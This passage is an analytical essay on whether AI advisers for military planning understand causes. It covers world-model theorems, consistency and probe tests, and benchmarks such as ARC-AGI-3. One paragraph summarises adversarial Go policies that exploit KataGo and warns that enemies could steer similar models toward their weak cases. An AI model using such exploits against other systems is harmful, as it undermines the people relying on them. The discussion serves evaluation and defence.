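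The recovery method again looks for the point where the agent's choice changes. Imagine an agent that has to try the same river crossing 100 times. It can meet its goal by succeeding at most *r* times or by succeeding more than *r* times, and it must choose which to pursue. If each attempt works 80 percent of the time, the best choice changes when *r* reaches 80. A researcher can therefore estimate the agent's chance of crossing from the value of *r* at which its choice changes.

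Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely on some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

An agent with only immediate goals does not need a world model. Richens and colleagues proved that even if such an agent always chooses the best next action, its choices may reveal nothing about the underlying probabilities. To pick the better of two crossings, it needs to know which one is more likely to work, but not whether the chances are 80 and 60 percent or 8 and 6 percent.

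This is consistent with the 2024 theorem, which shows that a whole causal network can be recovered from an agent that makes one decision at a time. That theorem's agent has to keep choosing well as conditions change, while the agent with immediate goals operates under fixed rules. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. For instance, a planner can pursue any goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, but may need to know it when someone interferes with one of them.

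### From the theorems to an adviser in use

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, which commanders and doctors never do. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible. The 2024 theorem allows hidden variables but excludes decisions that change the environment. It therefore applies better to a system that labels images than to one that recommends where to send a battalion, since the enemy will react when the battalion moves.

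Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the 2024 result to agents whose actions affect their environment, and applies it to settings with several agents and to sequences of decisions based on partial observations. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) continues this work for agents that must act when the relevant context is hidden. So the restriction to decisions that do not affect the environment probably only made the proof easier, as Richens and Everitt had suspected.

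A more serious criticism, made in the Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, is that the 2024 agent receives a description of each intervention from outside its world, whereas a real agent has to work out what has changed through its own senses. Richens and Everitt have a good answer to part of this. An agent that copes with unknown changes could also cope with known ones by ignoring the description, so the harder task requires at least as much knowledge as the easier one. But their converse result, that a causal model is *enough* for low regret, assumes that the agent knows what has changed. In the radio example, the causal system could not correct its estimate until the staff had captured an order.

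The set of changes is also larger than any real system has to handle, because it includes every mixture of local interventions on every variable in the environment. The theorem implies that a system without an accurate causal model must do badly under at least one of these changes, but it doesn't identify which one or show whether it will ever happen. The X-ray network trained on equal pneumonia rates did about as well in Indiana as at the original hospitals, although nobody had given it a causal model. That result covers only one new hospital, a tiny part of the range of changes in the theorem. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that withstands a smaller set of changes has learned some causal knowledge, though less than the full causal network.

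A causal model that can be recovered from an agent's behaviour may not amount to understanding. According to the Alignment Forum post, "world model" is a misleading name because it suggests that the agent consults an internal model when it decides, while the theorem concerns only what a researcher can infer from its behaviour. For example, an enormous table could list the best road for every possible description of the weather and the engineers' work. The researcher in the earlier example could query the table and recover a correct model of rain and floods, although the table contains only the names of roads. Whoever filled it in would have needed causal knowledge or a great many trials. Richens and colleagues likewise say their theorem shows that a world model is encoded in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

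As with a Chinese room for terrain, this would not matter to a user who could rely on the table's answers under every change. But no one can test every change, so people run experiments that probe trained models for evidence of how they reach their answers.

The theorems also leave out part of what domain understanding means here. In both, the researcher already knows what the agent is trying to achieve. An agent could encode every step by which tetracycline reaches a child's teeth and still refuse to give the drug to a dying child, if stained teeth scored worse than death. Low regret shows that an agent does well on the score it was given, but not that it understands the purpose of a rule or that the score matches what people want.

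Engineers can also build causal structure into a system. In *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026) added a module that arranges a model's internal variables into a network of causes. They changed something in a simulation and tested whether each model could pick out the correct next state from a set of candidates. In one test, with three bodies attracting each other by gravity, the module raised the success rate from 11 to 41 percent. Causal structure helped in this simulation, but the model with the module still picked the wrong state 59 percent of the time.

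Neither theorem applies to an adviser with a narrow task in a stable domain. If conditions do not change, the adviser does not need to withstand shifts, and if it only has to recommend the next step, it can do so without knowing any probabilities. Dennett's adding machine is safe for this reason. MYCIN also worked without a model of disease, except in cases like the fungus that unusual winds carried to a new region.

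But someone has to judge whether the domain is still stable, and that takes knowledge of causes. When a hospital buys new scanners, someone has to realise that the change may affect the X-ray network's performance, even though the patients' lungs are the same as before. Similarly, people could see the danger in the pneumonia model only because they knew why patients with asthma survived.

The 2024 theorem applies to anything that turns information into decisions, so the agent could be a route-planning tool, a commander and an engineer working together. If their joint decisions stay good through floods, damaged bridges and missing escorts, a causal model can be recovered from those decisions, even if the tool itself has learned only associations. This gives some support to the view that understanding must exist somewhere in the team, provided the engineer hears about changes in time and the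 commander listens to her.

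## How tests tell understanding from correct answers alone

A correct answer is evidence of understanding only if someone without understanding would probably have got it wrong. Suppose that 95 percent of the students who understand a subject pass an exam in it, and 5 percent of those who don't. If half the class understands the subject, a student who passes has a 95 percent chance of understanding it. Suppose a computer system would also pass 95 percent of the time if it understood the subject, but 90 percent of the time if it didn't, perhaps because it has seen millions of similar questions. If the chance that it understands is 50 percent before the exam, a pass raises that chance to only 51 percent.

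Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to catch the mistake. A keystone, in their terms, is a minimal set of questions that only a person with the correct understanding could get right. It is a valid test for a language model if the model can go wrong only in the ways people do. A model that answers the keystone correctly but still misuses the concept has what they call potemkin understanding, after the fake villages with nothing behind their facades.

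An exam score still predicts how well a model will answer more questions of the same kind. It may not predict how well the model will use the same knowledge in other ways, and researchers have several methods for testing whether it does.

| Test | What changes | What the tester measures | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered problem | A detail, such as a closed bridge | Accuracy against the familiar version | The system relied on the familiar version |
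| Counterfactual rule | The rule itself, such as how gravity works | Accuracy under the new rule | The system cannot find or apply a rule it has not learned |
| Explain, then apply | The task, from defining a concept to using it | Errors in use after a correct definition | The definition does not guide use |
| Equivalent questions | The wording or order, but not the facts | How often the answers agree | The answer depends on something irrelevant |
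| Internal probe | The system's internal state, in the stricter versions | Whether a fact is stored and affects the output | The system lacks the fact or does not use it |
| Recovery from behaviour | The question, many times over | Whether one map or law fits all the answers | The answers do not come from one consistent picture |

### Explaining a concept and then using it

Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme. It explained the scheme correctly, then wrote lines that did not rhyme, and when asked whether they rhymed, it answered that they did not. To find out how common such failures are, they tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 percent of the time. When a model defined a concept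 correctly, it also had to classify examples, produce an example that met certain constraints, and edit a text so that it did or did not fit the concept.

The reported failure rates were 55 percent for classifying and 40 percent each for producing and editing. The models misclassified about 28 percent of the examples. Because guessing gets half the classifications right, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled that error rate so that guessing would count as 100 percent failure. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling inflates the results, and halves all three rates. But the researchers report doubling only the classification figure, so the 40 percent rates should not be halved.

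Another test measured how often the models contradicted themselves. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so less than 2 percent of the time. In a different task, the models wrote new questions, answered them correctly or with a slight error as instructed, and then graded the answers. Here o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, grading about 33 percent of the answers wrongly compared with about 23 percent.

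All these models date from 2025 or earlier, but later experiments found related gaps in newer ones. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models judge whether a single item is acceptable with how well they list all the acceptable items. On one kind of task, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93 to 96 percent at judging, but GPT-5.1 scored 26 points lower at listing and Opus 8 points lower. Each model had almost no gap on one simple kind of task, but both had a large gap on code. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use. If it remains, a planning tool might approve a road when asked about it but omit that road when listing the options.

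*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) studied how language models reason about other people. A model might correctly answer that a shopper cannot know the milk in a sealed carton is sour, then wrongly predict that she will put it back on the shelf. On one set of such problems, accuracy was 21 to 72 points lower on questions about what people will do than on questions about what they know. The models included relatively small ones such as GPT-oss-20B, so these figures probably overstate the gap in the strongest systems. Different prompts and other interventions recovered part of the loss. In those cases the model had the relevant knowledge but needed help to use it, which a commander unaware of the problem would not provide.

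### Taxi routes through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple game to show why counting legal moves is a poor test of whether a model has learned the board. Players drop discs into a board with seven columns and a thousand rows until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, using no information about the board's current state, will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because a column is unavailable only once it is full.

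In the main experiment, the researchers used taxi rides to train transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The models learned to predict the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far. The training data included no map. One model was trained on shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest under varying traffic, and one on routes made of random turns. Nearly all the turns they predicted were legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time.

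The researchers then looked for equivalent situations that the models treated differently. If two routes take a taxi to the same corner and its destination is the same, the same onward routes should be possible. A model's compression score was the share of such cases in which it allowed the same onward routes. The researchers also added detours by replacing some of the model's turns with randomly chosen legal ones.

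| Training routes | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The three models performed almost equally well on the ordinary task, but two became useless when one turn in ten was replaced. Training only on efficient routes gives a model few examples of how to recover from a wrong turn.

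Vafa and colleagues also tried to recover a map from the third model's behaviour. They drew the streets that would make 6,400 of its routes possible. Some streets ran in impossible directions, and others had to pass above other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate gave a map much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that the model had an incoherent map, rather than a good one that it occasionally reproduced with errors.

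The same study tested language models on seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to determine the seating. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it treated them as equivalent only 21 percent of the time. This is a clear case of perfect accuracy alongside inconsistent judgments, but GPT-4 came out in 2023, so the result is no guide to current systems.

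### Maps and boards inside the models

A wrong turn alone does not show whether a model learned the wrong map or lost track of its position. To find out which, researchers examine the model's internal state, the numbers it computes as it processes each move. They train a simple second program, called a probe, to read a particular fact from those numbers.

Li and colleagues trained transformers only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving them the board or the rules, yet probes of the models could recover the position of the pieces. This is good evidence that learning to predict moves can produce a representation of the board. The quality of that representation depends on the training games. When Vafa and colleagues applied their own tests to Li's models, the one trained on artificial games did well and kept playing legally after forced changes to its moves, while the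 one trained on championship games failed immediately, although the two had looked similar on probes and counts of legal moves.

A probe can also find information that the model never uses. A stricter test changes the model's internal state and checks whether the output changes to match. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) did this in *World Modeling in Transformers* with the taxi model trained on random wandering. They took rides in which the taxi was one move from its destination and edited the model's record of the taxi's position to a different corner, also one move away but in another direction. If the model used this record, it should pick the correct move from the new corner. It did so in 93 percent of 200 cases, compared with none without the edit and 8 percent when they swapped in the record for a random corner.

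The researchers found that the model had a very accurate map. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the model correctly at least nine times in ten. They also found representations of the streets and of the direction to the destination. When they removed the representation of direction, the model still made legal moves but was much worse at reaching distant places.

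Although the model had a good internal map, the map drawn from its routes looked bad because the model lost track of its position on long rides. Training rides began about nine moves from their destination, while the test rides had a median length of 32 moves. When the model was still far from the goal on a long ride, its record of its position grew weak. Because it stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, the pattern for a wrong intersection could then become the most active, and the model would make a turn that was legal there but not where the taxi was. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct position, the share of these long rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

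This rebuttal seems convincing for the model it covers, but strengthening the position raised the share of successful rides on their detour test only from 63 to 72 percent. In the other two taxi models, which were trained on efficient routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read fewer than a fifth of the intersections, so the original verdict largely stands for those models.

They also showed that the compression score does not measure quite what its inventors intended. In all 146 pairs of routes, including the 94 that failed the test, the model represented both routes as reaching the same corner. The failures came from the difficulty of the long journey that followed. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already shortened the test journeys so that poor long-range planning would not be mistaken for an inaccurate map.

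### Orbits and unfamiliar laws

Kepler could predict where a planet would be without knowing why. Newton's law of gravity explained Kepler's ellipses and also covered things that Kepler's rules did not, such as how strongly the sun pulls on each planet. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

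Researchers trained a model on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it learned to predict new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to report the force on each planet. A model that already worked out motion from forces should need few examples for this. After seeing 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, it still predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then trained it to report the strength of the force across 10,000 simulated solar systems, and used software to find the formula that best fitted its answers in each of five samples. They got five different formulas, none of them Newton's, and three did not depend on distance. The software found the correct law every time from the answers of a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

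In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to the transformer's setup. The earlier study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the model no initial information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, the model represented the bins' positions in space only roughly, so it could hardly have computed distances. Liu and colleagues instead used plain coordinates and added noise during training to make the model more stable. What the model learned then depended on how many past positions it was given. Its internal state closely matched the shape of the ellipse when it was given 100 positions, and the gravitational force when it was given only two.

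So a transformer can learn something Newtonian if its design favors that. The evidence is weaker than in the taxi case, because Liu and colleagues simplified the original problem and found the forces with probes, which do not show that the model uses them. The models given more of the past learned ellipses rather than forces, yet they made better long-range predictions because noise affected them less, so understanding does not always improve performance. The ellipse is the better choice for predicting only where a planet will be next year. The force matters when conditions change, for instance if a second star drifts into the system.

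Large language models are trained on physics textbooks, so a question about real gravity tests little more than memory. Some researchers therefore test them on invented physical laws. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave three models five attempts each under altered physics. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three, GPT-5.5 two and Gemini 3.1 Pro one. Five attempts are too few to rank the models, since three passes out of five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The results do show that leading models in mid-2026 sometimes passed such tests but often failed.

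In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), models had to find the laws of unfamiliar worlds by experiment. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 64 percent of runs and Opus 4.7 in 45 percent. GPT-5.5 failed mostly because it did not consider the right kind of law or because its numerical methods broke down. In five of Opus's failed runs, its code did not match its correctly stated reasoning. Such a failure is weak evidence about whether the model had grasped the law, so a tester who sees only the final score could easily misread it.

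*Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) tested whether models could discover how circuits behave in the video game Minecraft and then build working ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded 26 percent of the time. Hints about what to investigate, such as how quickly a signal fades, helped most, roughly doubling every model's success rate without giving away the solution. Much of the difficulty was therefore in noticing what the models did not know. An adviser with the same weakness would be unlikely to warn a commander that an unfamiliar rule applied.

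### Absent understanding, partial understanding or a bad test

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls the science of machine reasoning "far from settled". Part of the disagreement is about what a failed test means, and the answer seems to vary by case. For the taxi models trained on efficient routes, both behaviour and internal evidence indicate that most of the map is missing. The model trained on random wandering had the map but could not always use it, which is better described as partial understanding. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that asking whether a model "has a world model" is too crude. They would ask which abilities it has, such as knowing the streets, tracking its position and heading for a goal, and when these work together.

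The potemkin results are harder to interpret because the study did not measure how people perform on the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues instead rely on examples of mistakes that they say no one who understood the concept would make. The LessWrong post replies that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply. Its author still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did, but this is also a guess.

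Some evidence suggests that experts would also fail some consistency tests. MYCIN's judges sometimes rejected prescriptions identical to their own, much as a language model may reject an example it generated. Clancey's physicians could apply rules they could not explain, which is the opposite of the language models' failure. Nobody would conclude from this that these doctors did not understand medicine, so a failed consistency test cannot by itself show that a machine or a person lacks understanding.

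Users need to know whether a model's failures follow the pattern they are used to seeing in people. A commander who hears a young officer explain correctly why heavy trucks should avoid soft ground can reasonably expect him to keep them off a soaked roadside. If language models often give the right explanation and then send the trucks there anyway, she cannot rely on their explanations in the same way. The potemkin study has no human comparison, so we can't tell from it how much less reliably a correct explanation predicts good decisions by models than by officers.

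### What the tests add for a buyer

These tests are useful because they can distinguish systems with similar accuracy. The three taxi models differed by at most three points on ordinary routes, but the one with by far the highest compression score was also by far the best at handling detours. The two Othello models looked alike on standard measures, but Vafa and colleagues' tests correctly identified the one that would break down. The same group's orbit study compared several types of network on Othello. Those whose learning better reflected the state of the board also did better on new tasks, such as working out which colour had more pieces.

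This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a handful of small models in worlds where researchers knew the true map or rules. None of the experiments checked whether a decision support system's results on these tests predicted its mistakes in use better than its accuracy did. Internal evidence can also mislead a buyer. Beckmann and colleagues compared the large random-wandering model with a smaller one whose record of the taxi's position was equally easy to read. The smaller model completed 78 percent of the detour rides and the larger one 63 percent, so a good internal map was not enough to show which model was more reliable.

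The detour test also measures accuracy, but on harder cases. A buyer who can list the changes a tool is likely to encounter, such as floods or damaged bridges, should measure how well it performs under them. Tests of understanding are more useful for changes that nobody has listed, but the evidence that they predict performance is weakest for those changes.

Equivalent questions can expose errors without anyone knowing the right answer. The staff could describe the same roads to a planning tool twice, in a different order, and see whether it picks the same one. If it switches from the northern road to the southern, and one road is clearly better, then one of its answers was wrong. This is useful because experts often disagree about the best plan, and the test is easy enough to repeat hundreds of times. However, it cannot catch a system that is consistently wrong. The pneumonia model, for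 example, would have rated patients with asthma as low-risk however the doctor worded the question.

*LLM Forensic Evaluation*, by Nias, Aryal and colleagues, suggests that having a panel read a tool's answers is a poor substitute for testing its understanding, for example by closing a bridge in an exercise and seeing whether the tool reroutes the column. Raters scored 240 language model responses to decision problems, some of them maritime, such as whether to engage or withdraw from an adversary's ship. On a five-point scale, the responses averaged between 3.4 and 4.2 for plausibility and for how easily someone could act on the advice. They averaged only 2.4 for making their assumptions, sources or reasoning clear, and the raters barely agreed on which responses did so. The study did not check whether the advice was right.

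## What changes when rules and situations are incompletely known

In chess and Go, both players know the rules, see the whole board and agree on what counts as winning, so a program can generate its own practice. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing about 44 million games against itself. All of these games followed the real rules and were scored correctly.

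A military staff cannot see everything that matters, the enemy adapts and deceives, the staff's rules need interpretation, and its orders state only part of what the commander wants. These four problems cause different kinds of failure. A planning program can run millions of simulated battles, but each one follows rules its designers wrote, so the program gets good at planning for their model of war.

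### Four gaps

**The present situation is partly hidden.** In 2014, the US command responsible for the Middle East expected Iraqi forces to hold the city of Mosul against a few thousand Islamic State fighters, but the city fell. In an opinion piece for the think tank CEPA, the consultants Rob Solly and Daniel Tarshish recall that the Iraqi troop figures included "ghost soldiers", who collected half their pay and never reported for duty. They argue that AI could not have prevented the city's fall, because even the best algorithm gives poor results from false data. That is probably right for a system that accepted the figures, but one that also compared them with food deliveries might have flagged them as doubtful.

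Machines can sometimes make good decisions when information is hidden. Poker programs, for example, have beaten leading professionals without seeing their cards. But the rules of poker determine which hands an opponent can hold and how likely each is at the start. Nobody had a comparable list of possibilities for Mosul, and one drawn up in advance might have left out the possibility that some of the army's soldiers existed only on paper.

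**The opponent adapts and deceives.** The enemy that feigned radio silence is one example, but the problem arises even in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, although it played too badly to beat human amateurs.

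KataGo had an excellent record, but a success rate is an average over a set of cases, and an enemy can influence which cases are in the set. In the earlier mixture example, the error rate was only 5.9 percent because nine cases in ten were familiar. The system got half of the unfamiliar cases wrong, so an enemy who works out which cases those are will try to produce only them. If several headquarters use similar models, one trick may work on all of them. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) warns that such an "algorithmic monoculture" reduces the variety of thinking that helps people recognise deception.

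**The rules need interpretation.** Rules of engagement often permit force against someone who shows "hostile intent". Suppose soldiers know for certain that an unarmed man is phoning their convoy's position to the enemy. They still have to decide whether this counts as hostile intent, and better sensors would not help them decide.

**The objective is only partly stated.** A commander who orders troops to seize a bridge by nightfall may not mention that it has to stay standing, because everyone present takes this for granted. A tool that ranks plans by speed of capture might recommend shelling the defenders until the bridge collapses.

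### Risk, uncertainty and small worlds

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to any group of similar cases with a known frequency. A champagne maker faces risk because he knows roughly how many bottles will burst, though not which ones, so he can treat the loss as a cost of production. An army with 200 trucks faces risk from breakdowns, but uncertainty about whether a neighbouring government will close its border next week.

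In *Decision Support Systems*, Tolk and Kunde (2010) apply a similar division to the German army. In a simple decision, anyone who has the facts knows what to do. In an automatable one, the staff has worked out the alternatives but is waiting for a missing fact. They would let machines take over both kinds and leave complex decisions to a commander with machine support. They also observe that existing methods mostly help with certainty and risk, while commanders most need help with uncertainty.

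People can state a probability even when they have no evidence for it. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1954) showed that anyone whose choices meet certain standards of consistency acts as if she had assigned probabilities to all the possibilities. Suppose a commander will use the northern road unless the chance that it is mined exceeds 5 percent. One officer guesses 1 percent and another 20 percent, and no record favours either guess. A program can calculate a best route from either number, but the staff may do better to look for a plan that is acceptable under both, such as a slower road that engineers have already cleared.

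Savage was cautious about where his theory applied. It requires a list of every possible state of the world, available action and consequence, which is feasible only in what he called a small world. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. She can add it to the bowl, break it into a saucer first or throw it away. With two possible states and three actions, she has six outcomes to compare.

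Savage thought that nobody could plan even a picnic by listing every possibility in advance. He thought the same of chess, which has too many possibilities to list. Computers have since become far better at chess because all its possibilities follow from known rules. In a military operation, somebody has to think of a possibility before a tool can include it. A tool that divides its confidence among "attack", "hold" and "withdraw" will give those three a total of 100 percent even if the enemy is about to surrender.

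### When experience deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about expert intuition. Kahneman studied its errors, while Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions quickly without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only when the environment contains regular cues to what will happen and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Experienced firefighters tend to meet both conditions, but stock pickers do not. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition can be trusted, because people can feel sure when neither condition holds.

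War meets the conditions for trustworthy intuition in some respects but not others. Kahneman and Klein named war and poker as environments that are very uncertain but still have valid cues. An armoured division needs fuel before it attacks, for example, so fuel trucks moving forward are a useful cue in most wars. Officers also see many convoys get stuck in mud, and they learn of it the same day. But a general may command only one campaign, and its result arrives months later and partly reflects luck and the enemy's mistakes. The same officer's intuition may therefore deserve trust about whether a convoy will get stuck, but not about whether bombing will make a government negotiate.

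Machines need much the same conditions. A system can learn only patterns that exist, and it needs feedback on whether its answers are right. Within those limits, machines have advantages because they can use cues too weak for people to notice, apply them consistently and pool the experience of a hundred units. But Kahneman and Klein noted that a statistical formula also needs a body of similar cases, a measurable standard of success and conditions stable enough that it is unlikely to become obsolete. Truck maintenance can meet these requirements, but strategy rarely does, and simulated practice can make up for this only as far as the simulation is accurate.

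Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who thought he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he was infecting them.

Military records can also list mistaken decisions as correct. On 29 August 2021, US forces in Kabul followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours, apparently mistook water containers for explosives, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The most senior US officer called it a "righteous strike", and the Pentagon admitted the error almost three weeks later, after journalists investigated. Anyone compiling training data before then would probably have labelled the strike a success.

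Decision support may also weaken the second condition for people. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat draw on the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who described a commander's ability to see what matters in a confusing situation. They argue that officers develop this ability by repeatedly making their own judgments and get less practice if they habitually defer to a machine.

### Games that do not explain their rules

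During 2026, leading models became much better at working out unstated rules. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests this with puzzle games. On each turn, the player sees a grid of coloured cells and chooses an action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. At least two of the ten people who tried each game solved every level on first exposure.

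The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a typical number for people who completed the same level:

> score for a level = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

If a person finishes a level in 10 actions and a model takes 100, the model scores 1 percent for that level. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a model that finished only the tutorial level, as efficiently as a person, would score 6.7 percent. When the benchmark came out in March, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent overall.

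ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 and 0.18 percent for the two models. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2 percent for that model in July. By September, the best score was 62.7 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

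Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent on the same games with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same basic setup and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that widely read reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Sol's score should be compared with Astra's 62.7 percent.

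OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved more than the first level. Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that any customer can use but not software built for the benchmark. A headquarters would presumably want the settings that work best, so the higher score is relevant. But it would have to test the whole setup it planned to use, because changing how a model retains its earlier reasoning can affect the result as much as changing the model.

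With the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. In another test, where it could run code, it built a model of a maze with moving patrols and wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. This is good evidence that a machine can form and correct a causal model of an unfamiliar environment. It weakens claims that machines fail when a situation differs from their training, such as the one Solly and Tarshish made and limited to "at least for now".

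It is less clear how far the skill carries over to other tasks. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public, so it may have trained the model on similar puzzles. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. That result does not cover Astra.

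| | Chess or Go | ARC-AGI-3 | Military operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | Fully visible | Displayed on a grid each turn | Partly hidden, with some false reports |
| Opponent | Follows the same known rules | None that learns to deceive | Adapts and deceives |
| Rules | Known | Unknown but fixed | Partly written and open to interpretation |
| Goal | Exact | Unknown, but the game confirms a win | Partly stated and liable to change |
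| Feedback | Immediate and unlimited | Immediate, sometimes with an undo button | Slow, rare and sometimes false |

ARC Prize itself notes that the games are deterministic, have closed-ended goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. They are small worlds, even though the player has to discover what is in them, and they meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Because a player can press a button to see what it does, the games are most like the parts of an operation where people can try things at little risk, such as finding out how a captured radio works. They are less like deciding whether a column is hostile, since a commander cannot fire on it to find out.

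### Rules that past cases cannot settle

Repeated experiments can reveal what a button does in a puzzle game, but they cannot settle what "hostile intent" covers in a rule of engagement, because that depends on what the people who wrote the rule were trying to achieve.

In *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart said rules have this "open texture" because legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not settled their aims for cases they did not imagine. Until someone brings a toy car to the park, nobody has decided how much quiet to give up for a child's pleasure. Legislators could settle everything in advance, Hart added, only if the world had a limited number of features and they knew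 them all, which would make it a small world in Savage's sense.

Lon Fuller argued in 1958 that even a rule's apparently clear cases depend on its purpose. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal as a memorial in a park where vehicles are banned. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but banning it may not serve the rule's purpose. Matching cases by appearance would class it with other trucks, and someone has to know which similarities matter to class it with statues instead.

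A system trained on thousands of past rulings could still predict how military lawyers would decide ordinary cases, which would be useful because most cases are ordinary. Unusual cases are harder because, as with the tetracycline rule, the wording alone does not show when to make an exception. Suppose an order forbids firing on unarmed drones near a border, and soldiers see one guiding enemy artillery. If the order exists to avoid provoking a neutral neighbour, whose drone it is matters most. If it exists to save ammunition, the soldiers should probably shoot.

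The proportionality test in the law of war is almost entirely open texture. Under Article 51 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Software can help to estimate the harm, but the advantage depends on the wider plan. Destroying a bridge on Monday may stop an enemy division from crossing, but the same strike may achieve little on Wednesday, after the division has crossed, even if every photograph and casualty estimate is the same.

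There is also no agreed way to weigh civilian lives against military advantage. In 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for a war crimes prosecutor wrote that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would be unlikely to assign the same relative values to the two. A system trained on past strikes would learn how earlier attackers weighed them, whether or not their judgments were lawful.

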